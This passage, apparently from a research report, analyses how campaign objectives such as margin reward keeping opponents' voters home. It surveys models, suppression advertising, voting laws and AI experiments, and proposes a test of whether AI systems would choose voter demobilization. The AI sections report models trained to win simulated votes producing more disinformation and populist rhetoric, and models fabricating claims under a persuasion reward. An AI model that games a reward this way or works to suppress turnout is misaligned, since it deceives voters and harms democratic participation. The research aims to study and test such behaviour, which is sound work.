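This is demobilization arithmetically, but it is hard to call it suppression, because nobody hinders or misleads the voters who stay home, and they get policies closer to their wishes. When Bierbrauer and colleagues apply the model to redistributive taxation, they find that tax policy typically serves the interests of the demobilized voters.

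In *Electoral Competition with Targeted Voting Costs*, Judd, Sasso and Steel (2024) model laws that make it harder for some citizens to vote. The model places a left-leaning and a right-leaning group of citizens on a policy line from −1 to 1. Citizens vote for the nearer platform if the difference between the platforms matters more to them than their cost of voting. The parties care only about which policy the winner enacts. The parties know the right-leaning group's cost of voting, but they don't know the left-leaning group's cost exactly.

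When voting becomes harder for the left, some moderate left-leaning citizens stay home. Both parties expect this and move their platforms to the right, the left party to stay competitive and the right party to turn its electoral advantage into policy it prefers. This shift undoes much of the original effect, because moderates on the left find the right party's platform more objectionable and have more reason to vote, while moderates on the right have less.

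Suppose the two groups are the same size, the platforms are at −0.4 and 0.4 on the policy line, and voting initially costs everyone 0.2 in the same units.

| | Left turnout | Right turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 90% | 90% |
| Cost for the left rises to 0.4, platforms unchanged | 80% | 90% |
| Both platforms then move right by 0.05 | 85% | 85% |

In this invented example, the law would produce a ten-point gap in turnout if the platforms stayed fixed. A small shift by both parties closes the gap, though a different shift would leave some of it. In the model itself, the law has a negligible effect on each party's chance of winning, but policy moves away from the targeted group whichever party wins. It moves further when the targeted group is larger.

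Judd and colleagues show that the change in platforms can give a party a reason to target its opponents' supporters even when such a law hardly affects the election result. A small measured effect on votes therefore does not prove that the law was harmless or that its sponsors had nothing to gain. An optimizer that counted only votes would leave out the incentive created by the change in platforms, and it would overestimate the votes gained if it ignored the rival's response.

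### An incumbent who excludes swing voters

Robinson and Torvik (2009), in *The Real Swing Voter's Curse*, find conditions in which an incumbent would rather keep swing voters from voting than the rival's supporters. Their model has three groups of equal size: one leans toward the incumbent, one leans toward the opposition, and one consists of swing voters, who care less about ideology. Both politicians offer voters money, and the winner keeps whatever income from office is left over. The incumbent can also use violence to exclude one group from the election, at a fixed cost.

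In a free election, both politicians direct all their offers to swing voters, because a given sum wins more votes among them. Let λ be the number of votes a payment wins among swing voters divided by the number it would win in another group. A high λ makes the election expensive for the winner. Excluding swing voters leaves the politicians competing for people whose votes hardly respond to money, so both offer less.

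In the table, λ is 4 and excluding the opposition's supporters would raise the incumbent's chance of re-election to 60%. The last column leaves out the cost of the violence itself, which is the same whichever group the incumbent excludes.

| Incumbent's choice | Chance of re-election | Expected income from office (free election = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Free election | 50% | 100 |
| Exclude swing voters | 50% | **133** |
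| Exclude the opposition's supporters | **60%** | 120 |

Excluding swing voters benefits the incumbent because he keeps more if he wins, but it does not raise his chance of winning. An incumbent who cared only about winning would exclude the opposition's supporters instead. The incumbent in this example would also make that choice if it raised his chance of re-election above about 63%.

If λ is 2 or less, excluding swing voters brings no gain, even when violence costs nothing. With one group excluded, each remaining vote has more influence on the result, so politicians raise their offers again. Swing voters are more likely to be the target when money sways them easily and when the other groups are only loosely attached to their parties.

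Robinson and Torvik point to Zimbabwe, where a report on the elections around independence in 1980 found the worst intimidation in areas where both liberation parties had support. There were fewer allegations in areas committed to one party. In 2000, the ruling party's militias set up camps in Bikita West, a constituency that the opposition had narrowly won. These cases fit the model, but they would also fit an incumbent who only wanted to win seats, since a vote matters most in a contested district whichever group casts it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require evidence about whom the militias attacked within those districts.

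### What margin does to platforms

Demobilizing seems like a good reason to replace margin with vote count, for which r is 0, as the objective. But the switch also affects policy positions if the optimizer chooses them.

In the simplest version of Wolf and Meir's model of costly voting, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and their voting costs are spread evenly over the same range. Each candidate's best position can then be worked out directly, and the gap between the platforms is (1 − β)/2, where β is the exchange rate.

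| β | Platforms | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (vote count) | 0.25 and 0.75 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 21.9% |
| 1 (margin) | both at 0.5 | 0% |

Candidates who maximize votes take positions a quarter of the way in from each end of the policy spectrum. Those who maximize their margin meet in the middle, where nobody has a reason to vote because the platforms are identical. Turnout falls to zero because the model leaves out party loyalty and civic duty, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

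An example with an electorate of 10,000 shows why β matters. At the vote-maximizing platforms, each candidate gets 1,875 votes. If the left candidate moves from 0.25 to 0.29, her vote falls by 12 to 1,863 and her rival's falls by 196 to 1,679. Nearly all of the rival's lost voters stay home because the platforms now differ less. The move raises the left candidate's margin by 184 votes, so she would make it if she were maximizing her margin but not if she were maximizing her own vote count.

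Margin therefore pulls platforms together in this model largely because it rewards lower opposing turnout. Setting β to 0 removes both the reward and the pull. Wolf and Meir call competition for the margin the model's one force against polarization, so anyone who drops margin as the objective of an optimizer that writes policy should expect platforms to be further apart and turnout to be higher. A β of 0.5 would only be a compromise, since each opposing voter who stayed home would still be worth half a vote.

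The distance between the platforms also depends on the voters. Candidates move apart when turnout responds strongly to the difference between them. Wolf and Meir show that an electorate with higher voting costs and lower turnout can still have less polarized candidates.

Margin also moderates platforms less dependably when voters stay home because their own candidate is too far from their views, known as alienation. If voters are evenly spread and some abstain for this reason, the platforms do not approach the middle even as β approaches 1. If voters are concentrated at the two extremes, there may be no stable pair of platforms. In one such case, Wolf and Meir give a computer-assisted proof that no stable pair exists once β reaches about 0.92.

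None of this gives a campaign with a settled platform a reason to keep margin as its goal. A program that canvasses by text message using only approved material cannot move the candidate toward the centre, so a margin objective would still reward it for lower turnout among opponents, but without moderating policy.

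## What real campaigns and election laws show

If campaigns want to win, the arithmetic implies that they will value an opposing voter's absence about as much as one more vote of their own, and will seek it mainly where the result is in doubt. Both predictions are hard to check because campaigns rarely publish their objectives and have good reason to hide any aim of lowering turnout. But a few insiders have talked, and researchers have studied advertising, voting laws and turnout.

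### What campaigns have said

Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign gave the plainest statement of intent to lower an opponent's turnout. Twelve days before the election, Joshua Green and Sasha Issenberg of Bloomberg Businessweek quoted a senior official as saying, "We have three major voter suppression operations under way". The targets were idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans, whom Hillary Clinton needed to win by wide margins. The official may have used the term loosely, to include lawful attacks on Clinton's record that left her supporters unenthusiastic.

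At a rally in Pennsylvania that December, Trump said that it was "almost as good" when Black voters who had doubts stayed home. An opposing voter who stayed home improved his margin by one vote, compared with two for one who switched to him, and added nothing to his own vote count.

In 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a database from the 2016 campaign that sorted voters in 16 battleground states into groups. One group, labeled "Deterrence", included about 3.5 million Black Americans. The campaign denied trying to keep people from voting, and the label alone does not show what messages those voters received.

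Days after Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, the Republican strategist Karl Rove made a similar charge on Fox News, saying that Obama had succeeded by "suppressing the vote". He meant that Obama's advertisements had made Mitt Romney so unappealing that people who disliked Obama stayed home. This is much weaker evidence, because Rove was explaining his own side's defeat and because campaigning that year raised overall turnout in the most heavily targeted states.

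### Who saw suppression advertising in 2016

Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studied the advertisements voters saw rather than what campaigns said. Their program, EScope, worked like an ad blocker but copied advertisements instead of hiding them, and recorded who saw each one, when, and where it linked. About 13,500 people ran it during the six weeks before the 2016 election, and 10,441 completed a survey about themselves and their politics. The survey firm GfK recruited the participants, who resembled the US voting-age population in race, education, income and several other respects.

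After the election, GfK and TargetSmart, a company that compiles voter files, matched the participants to official turnout records, accepting a match only if all the identifying information agreed. A voter file is good evidence that someone voted but poorer evidence that someone did not, because a person with no match may have voted under slightly different details. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to fill these gaps, and the resulting turnout rates were close to national rates.

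Researchers identified 59,771 voter suppression ads on Facebook, of four types: calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side. None of the sponsors had reported their campaigns to the Federal Election Commission or the Internal Revenue Service. Some of the ads came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation.

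The ads were concentrated in battleground states, and within those states on nonwhite residents of "minority counties", where most of the voting-age population was nonwhite. The pattern remained after Kim and colleagues adjusted for income, education and party. Barncard reports in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that these residents received four times as many suppression ads as their white neighbors and nearly ten times as many as white people in white-majority counties outside the battlegrounds. Other political ads did not follow this racial and geographic pattern.

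This fits the prediction that campaigns seek opponents' absence mainly in contested places, although the statistical evidence for the combined effect of race, county and state is modest (P = 0.04). The study defines a battleground as a state where the final margin was under 5 points, which nobody knew when the ads ran. Both sides campaigned hard in Ohio, but the final margin there was 8 points, so it is not among the 12 battlegrounds listed in Kim and colleagues' media brief. Misclassifying states this way probably makes the concentration in battlegrounds look weaker than it was.

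We can only infer whether the sponsors wanted Clinton's supporters to stay home. Kim and colleagues classified ads partly by the party of the person who saw them, so an attack on Clinton could count as suppression when it reached a Democrat but not when it reached a Republican. Some sponsors of third-party ads may sincerely have wanted votes for that party. For a sponsor who cared about Trump's margin over Clinton, however, a Clinton voter who moved to a third party helped exactly as much as one who stayed home. The Russian agency may have had other aims, since it also sent divisive messages to conservatives.

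### Did the ads lower turnout?

Kim and colleagues estimated the effect on turnout by comparing people who had seen at least one suppression ad with people who had seen none. They weighted the second group to match the first on 35 characteristics, including party, income and past turnout. Turnout was 65.89% among those who had seen an ad and 67.75% among those who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. They also made a stricter comparison, using only pairs of people who were identical on all 35 characteristics. The difference was then 5.7 points, but this method excluded most of the sample.

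The differences were much larger in the places and groups that received the most ads.

| Group | Turnout of those who saw the ads, compared with similar people who did not |
|---|---|
| All participants | −1.9 points |
| Residents of battleground states | −5.8 |
| Nonwhite residents of battleground states | −7.5 |
| Nonwhite residents of minority counties | −15 |
| Nonwhite residents of minority counties in battleground states | −17.3 |

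News coverage has mostly used a different number for the last group, 14.2 points. This is the turnout gap between nonwhite residents of minority counties in battleground states who saw the ads and white residents of other counties in other states who did not. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026) describes the comparison correctly. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) wrongly presents it as a drop in turnout. The two groups also differ in race, county and state, so the 14.2 points cannot be the effect of the ads alone.

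The two figures are also hard to reconcile with census data. If exposed members of the targeted group voted at a rate 17.3 points below unexposed members and 14.2 points below the unexposed white group, then unexposed members voted at a rate about 3 points above the unexposed white group. But Kim and colleagues cite census data that put nonwhite turnout about 12 points below white turnout in 2016. The weighting might explain the discrepancy, or the estimate for this small group might be too imprecise. Kim and colleagues warn that some subgroup estimates have wide margins of error.

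A bigger problem is that nobody assigned the ads at random. Advertisers and Facebook chose who saw them, and may have chosen people who were less likely to vote anyway. Young Mie Kim, the lead author, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the sponsors sought out "weaker links", Democrats who disliked their candidate or distrusted politicians. Many such people would have stayed home without any ads. Kim and colleagues point out that users do not choose which ads they see, which removes one source of bias that affects studies of ordinary posts. The 35 characteristics include candidate preference and past turnout, which should remove some of the bias from targeting, and a check against 2012 turnout found little sign of a spurious effect. Neither can rule out that some Democrats lost enthusiasm during 2016 and were shown the ads as a result.

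The average effect also depends on the comparison group. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in turnout between people who saw suppression ads and either people who saw only other political ads or people who saw no political ads. Splitting the comparison group makes any real difference harder to detect, so these results don't refute the main estimate, but they do make it look less certain.

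### The 4.7 million missing votes

Kim and colleagues write that the 1.86-point difference amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally, and they compare this with a Clinton popular-vote lead of 4.9 million, but neither number is reliable.

Dividing 4.7 million by 1.86% gives 253 million people, which is roughly the entire adult population of the United States. The calculation therefore treats every adult as having seen a suppression ad. But the 1.86 points are the difference between people who saw one and people who didn't, so the right formula is

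votes lost = adults × share who saw an ad × 0.0186

The loss would be about 1.2 million votes if a quarter of adults saw one, and about 470,000 if a tenth did. The figure for Clinton's lead appears to contain a similar mistake, since 2% of the adult population is about 5 million. She led by about 2.9 million votes, or 2% of those cast.

A national total would not show whether the ads decided the election, because the Electoral College made only a few states matter. Clinton lost Wisconsin by just under 23,000 votes. If seeing the ads lowered turnout by 1.86 points, they would have had to reach about 1.2 million people who would otherwise have voted for her to account for that margin. She received only about 1.4 million votes there. With the 5.8-point estimate for battleground states, reaching about 400,000 would have been enough. So the claim that suppression ads made Clinton lose Wisconsin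 is plausible only if the larger and less certain estimate is correct.

The 12 battleground states have less than a third of the country's adults. If turnout fell by 5.8 points among people who saw the ads there but by only 1.9 points overall, the ads must have had almost no effect elsewhere. People in battleground states did see more of the ads, which might explain the difference. Or sponsors may have chosen their audiences more carefully in those states and so reached more people who were going to stay home anyway.

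### Evidence from Twitter and randomized trials

Earlier studies of Russian content in 2016 mostly found no effect. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers to the posts in people's Twitter feeds and found no meaningful relationship between seeing Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting behavior. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures, and strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

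That audience makes the study a poor test of demobilization, because a message cannot keep Clinton voters home if hardly any of them see it. Kim and colleagues also object that the Twitter studies covered unpaid posts, inferred exposure from the accounts people followed, and relied on self-reported votes.

Randomized trials avoid the selection problem in both kinds of study. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the 2020 US presidential campaign. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 23 a week.

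Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, overall or among Black and Hispanic users. The results rule out an effect larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper gives the limit as 0.0069 "percentage points", but a trial of this size could not be so precise, so the number must be a proportion.) This is evidence against a general tendency for online political ads to lower turnout. The trial removed every political ad, so it measured their combined effect, and suppression ads may have been a tiny part of the mix in 2020. It therefore doesn't directly contradict the 2016 findings.

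The trial's data also show that each party aimed its presidential ads mainly at its own supporters. About 46% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw asked for donations, and 26% were meant to persuade. Users in swing states saw more political ads than users elsewhere. The parties were therefore concentrating on contested places, which fits the arithmetic, but they were not spending much on their opponents' voters. This may be because their own supporters were cheaper to reach and responded better.

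A second trial measured the effects of a campaign that did advertise to the other side. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen et al., 2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning organization, to turn voters in five battleground states against Trump and toward Joe Biden in 2020. Over eight months, people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 ads each, and a randomly chosen control group saw none of them.

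The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout, but turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. The fall is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups is barely statistically significant (P = 0.036). *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results from the original data. It also found larger effects using a different statistical method, including a significant effect on average turnout.

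Taken at face value, the estimates imply that keeping opponents home this way is very expensive. The campaign spent about $5 per person in the treatment group. The Trump leaners had modeled support scores of 60 to 70. If, in line with those scores, 65% of those who stayed home would have voted for Trump and 35% for Biden, each abstention would improve Biden's margin by 0.3 votes on average. With turnout down 0.3 points, each vote of margin would cost nearly $6,000. The same calculation for the Biden leaners gives a little over $4,000. Neither figure counts people who switched sides, because the trial could not measure vote switching.

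Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could not plausibly have decided the 2016 election through turnout. The campaign they studied cost about 60 times as much and moved turnout by less than a point. This comparison is weaker evidence against the findings of Kim and colleagues, whose data include many sponsors besides the Russian agency and whose ads had a different purpose. Even so, a 17-point effect from Facebook ads would be far larger than any the randomized trials have found, and selection seems likelier to explain most of it.

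### Restrictive voting laws

Legislators can make voting harder for a whole state at once while their own campaigns spend little. If they do this to win elections, restrictive laws should be most common where a party has enough power to pass them but could lose that power at the next election.

In *Jim Crow 2.0?* (2013), Keith Bentele and Erin O'Brien examined voting restrictions that US states proposed or passed from 2006 to 2011, such as photo identification requirements and cuts to early voting. Legislators proposed more restrictions where minority turnout was higher, and states under Republican control were more likely to pass them. Bentele and O'Brien concluded that the laws were partisan, strategic and tied to race.

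William Hicks and three co-authors tested the role of competition more directly in *A Principle or a Strategy?* (2015). They studied about 1,000 voter identification bills from 2001 to 2012, nearly 100 of which became law. A larger share of Republicans in the legislature made a state more likely to adopt such a law, and this effect was much stronger in competitive states. A sincere belief that identification prevents fraud would not obviously produce that pattern, since legislators in safe states have as much reason to worry about fraud. But competition is only part of the explanation, because Kansas and Tennessee, both safely Republican in presidential elections, adopted strict photo identification laws in 2011.

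The laws appear to have done little for the parties that passed them. Enrico Cantoni and Vincent Pons's *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (2021) followed voters nationwide from 2008 to 2018 and compared changes in turnout in states that adopted strict laws with changes in states that did not. With 1.6 billion observations, it found no negative effect on registration or turnout, overall or for any group by race, age, gender or party. An earlier study by Zoltan Hajnal and colleagues had reported large effects on minority turnout, but Justin Grimmer and colleagues showed that the result depended on unreliable survey data and did not hold under other reasonable analyses.

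The laws may still have stopped some people from voting, even though they had no effect on average turnout. Grimmer and Jesse Yoder studied the roughly 3% of North Carolina voters who lacked an accepted form of identification. The state required photo identification in its 2016 primary, but a court suspended the law before the general election that November. The law lowered these voters' turnout, relative to that of other voters, by 0.7 percentage points in the primary and 2.6 points in the general election. Some of them may have stayed home in November because they did not know the law had been suspended.

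At these rates, an effect on individuals can barely change the margin. Among a million voters, 3% is 30,000 people, and a 2.6-point fall in their turnout keeps 780 of them home. If 60% of the 780 back the other party, the sponsors lose 312 votes and their opponents lose 468. The margin changes by 156 votes, or less than 0.02 points. That would matter only in an extraordinarily close election, such as the 2000 presidential election in Florida. Bush won there by 537 votes out of about 6 million, and the same effect would have moved the margin by more than 900.

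These small effects don't explain why parties fought so hard over the laws. Legislators may have overestimated the effects, as their opponents did. Opponents may also have offset a modest fall in turnout, since Cantoni and Pons found that campaigns contacted nonwhite voters more often after strict laws took effect. A law can also shift policy toward its sponsors even if it hardly changes who wins, as in the models of platform competition.

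### The one-party South

The American South in the first half of the twentieth century is the hardest case for the contested-area prediction, which implies that a party sure of winning gains nothing by keeping one more opponent from voting. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that removed most Black citizens, and many poor white ones, from the electorate. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. These rules then stayed in place for decades in states where the Democratic Party faced almost no opposition.

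It matters whether competition disappeared before the laws or because of them, and scholars disagree. V. O. Key, in *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), argued that the laws mostly formalized a victory that White Democrats had already won through violence, fraud and social pressure. J. Morgan Kousser disputed this in *The Shaping of Southern Politics* (1974). He found that opposition parties were still a serious threat in much of the region before the laws passed, and that turnout and opposition voting fell sharply once the laws took effect.

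North Carolina fits Kousser's account well. An alliance of Republicans and Populists won control of the legislature in 1894 and the governorship in 1896. Democrats regained power in 1898 after a campaign of open racial intimidation, and in 1900 they secured a constitutional amendment that disenfranchised most Black voters. The state was still contested when the restrictions came, but not afterward. Mississippi and South Carolina are closer to Key's account, because Democrats there had already crushed most of the opposition by force in the 1870s.

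In his 2012 paper *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Suresh Naidu estimated the laws' effects by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where one state had adopted a restriction and the other had not. Poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8% to 22% and raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1% to 7%. The laws therefore reduced competition, but effects of that size could not have created one-party rule everywhere without the earlier violence and fraud.

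On this evidence, the South is only partly a counterexample. States adopted many of the laws while an opposition still had a chance, as the prediction requires, but the prediction doesn't explain why the laws lasted. A safe district may be safe only because a large group cannot vote there. In Mississippi, fewer than 7% of Black adults were registered in 1964, and about 60% were by 1967, after the Voting Rights Act. A party that looked only at the next election would have seen little value in keeping these people off the rolls, but they could eventually have helped form a majority against it.

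The disenfranchisers also had aims beyond winning. Many said openly that they wanted white rule for its own sake, and the same laws weakened poor white voters who might have challenged the Democratic Party's leaders from within. An objective based only on general-election vote totals would not capture these aims.

### Negative advertising

Campaigns can lawfully try to lower turnout by attacking the other candidate, but political scientists have argued for three decades about whether this works. Stephen Ansolabehere, Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues started the modern dispute in 1994 with *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?* They showed people a news broadcast containing a campaign ad and varied only whether the ad was positive or negative. People who saw the negative version were 5 percentage points less likely to say they intended to vote. In the 1992 Senate elections,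 turnout was also lower where campaigns were more negative.

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. An intention that someone states minutes after seeing an ad may not last until Election Day, and states with negative campaigns differ from other states in many other ways. Later results were mixed, according to Aggarwal and colleagues. A study of the 1990 Senate campaigns found higher turnout where campaigns were more negative, as did research that estimated people's exposure from their television habits. Other surveys found no relationship.

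In 2007, Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner combined the results of 111 studies in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*. They found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning lowers turnout or wins votes for the attacker, though it did seem to reduce trust in government slightly. Allcott and colleagues count their null result for 2020 as evidence against the idea that political ads reduce turnout.

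However, most of this research measures overall turnout, while a campaign benefits from a difference in turnout between the two sides. An attack could bring out four more in every thousand of the attacker's supporters and keep home four in every thousand of the target's. In an evenly divided electorate, average turnout would not change, so a study measuring it would find no effect. The attacker's margin would still improve by four votes per thousand voters.

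Studies that measure the two sides separately have found some signs of this. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, one study found that partisan messages raised turnout among people on the same side and lowered it among people on the other. Another found that negative ads demobilize only people who have already chosen a candidate and then see that candidate attacked, a description that fits opposing voters. Acronym's campaign against Trump had the same pattern of effects, though the rise in turnout among Biden leaners was slightly larger and more certain than the fall among Trump leaners.

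## Testing an AI system on an election objective

Real campaigns provide only indirect evidence of what an objective rewards. A researcher testing an AI system can change its objective and see whether its choices change too. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind in which the system could lower its opponent's turnout. The closest experiment trained language models to win votes from simulated voters who had to vote.

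### Simulated voters who must choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write one-paragraph campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates. A model wrote two speeches for each biography. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty voters with different personalities, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each voter read both speeches, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the speeches.

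El and Zou used two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model on the speech that most voters preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other speech. *Text feedback* does this too, but also trains the model to predict what each voter thought of the two speeches.

They then had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new biographies. They measured the *excess win rate*, which is the number of percentage points by which a trained model's success rate exceeds 50%.

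| Model | Excess win rate | Speeches with disinformation | Speeches with populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.0 | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.2 | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 6.4% | 25.0% |

Both side effects grew in all four cases, although the instructions told the models to stay faithful to the biography. The paper's abstract combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric. The Qwen model with those side effects gained only 2.4 points. The increases are relative, so 22.3% more disinformation means a rise from 5.7% of speeches to 7.0%.

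"Disinformation" here means any number that did not appear in the prompt, so the measure excludes lies without numbers. When El and Zou described the voters by age, sex, education, income and location instead of personality, the largest gain rose to 7.1 points and populist rhetoric still increased, but the average change in disinformation was zero. The finding about populism therefore seems more robust than the one about disinformation.

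The experiment measures the side effects of competing for votes. It cannot show whether a model would try to lower opposing turnout, because the model has no way to do so. Every simulated voter must pick a speech, so turnout is always 100%, and vote count, vote share and margin rise and fall together. Both speeches also promote the same candidate, so there are no opposing voters in the usual sense.

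There is better evidence that side effects of this kind are common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in mock trials based on records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The reward was almost entirely the increase in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10%, the models went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrication easier to identify than in a campaign speech.

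Fabrication was associated with larger changes in belief, but so were some honest methods, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish fabrication from these honest methods. A margin objective has the same defect when it gives equal value to a new supporter and an opposing voter who stays home.

### A simulation in which agents can stay home

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) describes a simulation whose agents can abstain from voting. The 20,000 agents have demographic profiles from US census data and connections from a real Twitter network. They read posts, reply to them, follow one another and report how likely they are to vote. On election day, each agent answers 1 if it voted and 0 if it didn't.

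The simulation tested two nonpartisan messages modeled on a Facebook experiment with 61 million people. One was a banner urging people to vote. The other, a social version of the banner, added a count of users who planned to vote and named some whom the agent followed. When shown to every agent, the banner raised turnout by 1.2% and the social version raised it by 5.6%.

Shirani and Bayati wrote the messages themselves, and no program chose actions to advance an electoral objective. The agents did not vote for a candidate. Their profiles include a political leaning, so a researcher could in principle count each side's turnout separately, but the experiment measured only total turnout.

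In the simulation, the social message's direct effect on turnout was about 3.9%, ten times the 0.39% found in the Facebook experiment. The simulated agents saw the messages for weeks and had few distractions, which may explain some of the difference. Testing a campaign optimizer on such agents could also make turnout look ten times as easy to change as it is.

### Campaigning agents in 2026

Newer work has put AI systems in more realistic campaigns, but mostly to study persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models are more persuasive than actual campaign advertisements. This helps show how easily an AI system could persuade voters, but not whether it would choose persuasion over other tactics.

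In *ElecTwit*, Bao (2026) had language models play two candidates and 16 voters on a copy of Twitter. Voters could abstain in the daily polls but were required to vote at the end. A few abstained anyway. Bao recorded which of 25 persuasion techniques the models used and did not compare electoral objectives. With only 11 simulations, it is also hard to tell whether the most successful candidate model was better or luckier.

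In *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), human players ran bots that campaigned for four weeks among simulated citizens, who then voted. Because the players had their own aims and judgment, it would be difficult to attribute a bot's choice of target to a stated objective. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that groups of coordinated AI agents could carry out targeted voter suppression or mobilization. This prediction still needs to be tested.

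### The computer science of election control

Computer scientists have asked how hard it is to calculate the best way to change an election's result, a problem they call *election control*. *Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) studies an attacker who sends a message to a limited number of people in a social network. Those people may influence their friends, who may influence others. In the paper's model, everyone votes, and in a two-candidate race an opposing voter who is influenced switches sides.

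If the attacker wants to maximize the margin, the quantity to maximize is

change in expected margin = 2 × expected number of opposing voters influenced

The 2 is the value of persuading one voter when r is 1. A simple procedure repeatedly picks the person who adds most to the expected margin, given those already chosen, until the budget runs out. This always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Guaranteeing a better fraction is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

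Maximizing the probability of victory is much harder. Wilder and Vorobeychik prove that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best possible result is NP-hard, even with two candidates and no randomness. Suppose a candidate trails by 400 votes to 600 and can only persuade. The first 100 switches leave her chance of winning at zero, and the 101st raises it to 100%. A program that chooses people to persuade one at a time therefore has no measure of progress until it has almost finished.

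These results concern the worst case, and the approximate methods often came close to the best answer in Wilder and Vorobeychik's experiments. Still, the results give a developer a practical reason to replace probability of winning with margin. In a single contest, that change usually leaves r at 1, but across many districts it removes the reason to favor contested districts.

Maximizing the margin can also be hard when there are several candidates. In *Election Manipulation on Social Networks with Messages on Multiple Candidates*, Castiglioni, Ferraioli and colleagues (2019) model an attacker who can praise or criticize any candidate. They prove that, for some ways voters might respond to the messages, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best margin unless P = NP.

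One example has five voters and five candidates. A message praising the attacker's candidate wins her a second vote, which ties her with a rival. A message against that rival then moves his two voters to two different candidates, and she wins with two votes. Those two voters helped her without voting for her, as they would have by staying home.

The older problem of *control by deleting voters* comes closest to demobilization. The task is to determine whether removing at most k voters can make a chosen candidate win. This is easy to compute when the candidate with the most votes wins. In a two-candidate race, a candidate who trails 400 to 600 needs 201 opposing voters removed, about twice the number she would need to persuade. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, who began this line of research with *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992), showed that the deletion problem is NP-hard under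 Condorcet's rule, which elects a candidate who would beat each of the others one-on-one. In this problem, the attacker knows every vote and can remove anyone, so an easy calculation does not imply an easy or cheap campaign.

### A proposed test

The following test is this report's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It gives one AI system a forecast, an objective and a menu of actions, with each action's effect on the campaign's votes, its opponents' votes and abstentions. Only the objective and the forecast change between trials. The system picks an action and writes no messages, so the test avoids training a model to discourage voters, which an extension of El and Zou's method might do.

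A formula should calculate the election results, because simulated voters would add their own errors. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as voters, uses elections small enough for a program to check every possible ballot. The same approach would let a researcher identify the best action in every run and distinguish a miscalculation from a deliberate refusal.

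An informative test would offer the system a choice between mobilizing 30 supporters and keeping x opponents home, and vary x across many runs. The table shows the smallest x at which keeping opponents home becomes the better option. The three actions in the running example would make a poor test by themselves because persuasion beats demobilization by only one vote under the margin objective.

| Objective | Leading 600–400 | Trailing 400–600 |
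|---|---|---|
| Vote count or eligible share | Never | Never |
| Margin in votes | 31 | 31 |
| Share of votes cast | 20 | 42 |

Dividing 30 by the system's switching point gives a rough measure of the exchange rate it is acting on. Testing for the probability-of-winning objective requires a closer race, such as 505–495, because at 600–400 neither option noticeably changes that probability. If the forecasting error has a fixed standard deviation of 30 votes, the predicted switching point is 31 whichever side is ahead.

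A second part would use the three districts from the earlier example. The party is tied in one, trails by 5 points in another and leads by 20 in the third. Each district has 1,000 voters who would turn out if the system did nothing. The system can act in only one district, where it can mobilize 30 supporters, persuade 18 opponents or keep 40 opponents home.

| Objective | Predicted action | Predicted district |
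|---|---|---|
| Total own votes | Mobilize 30 | Any |
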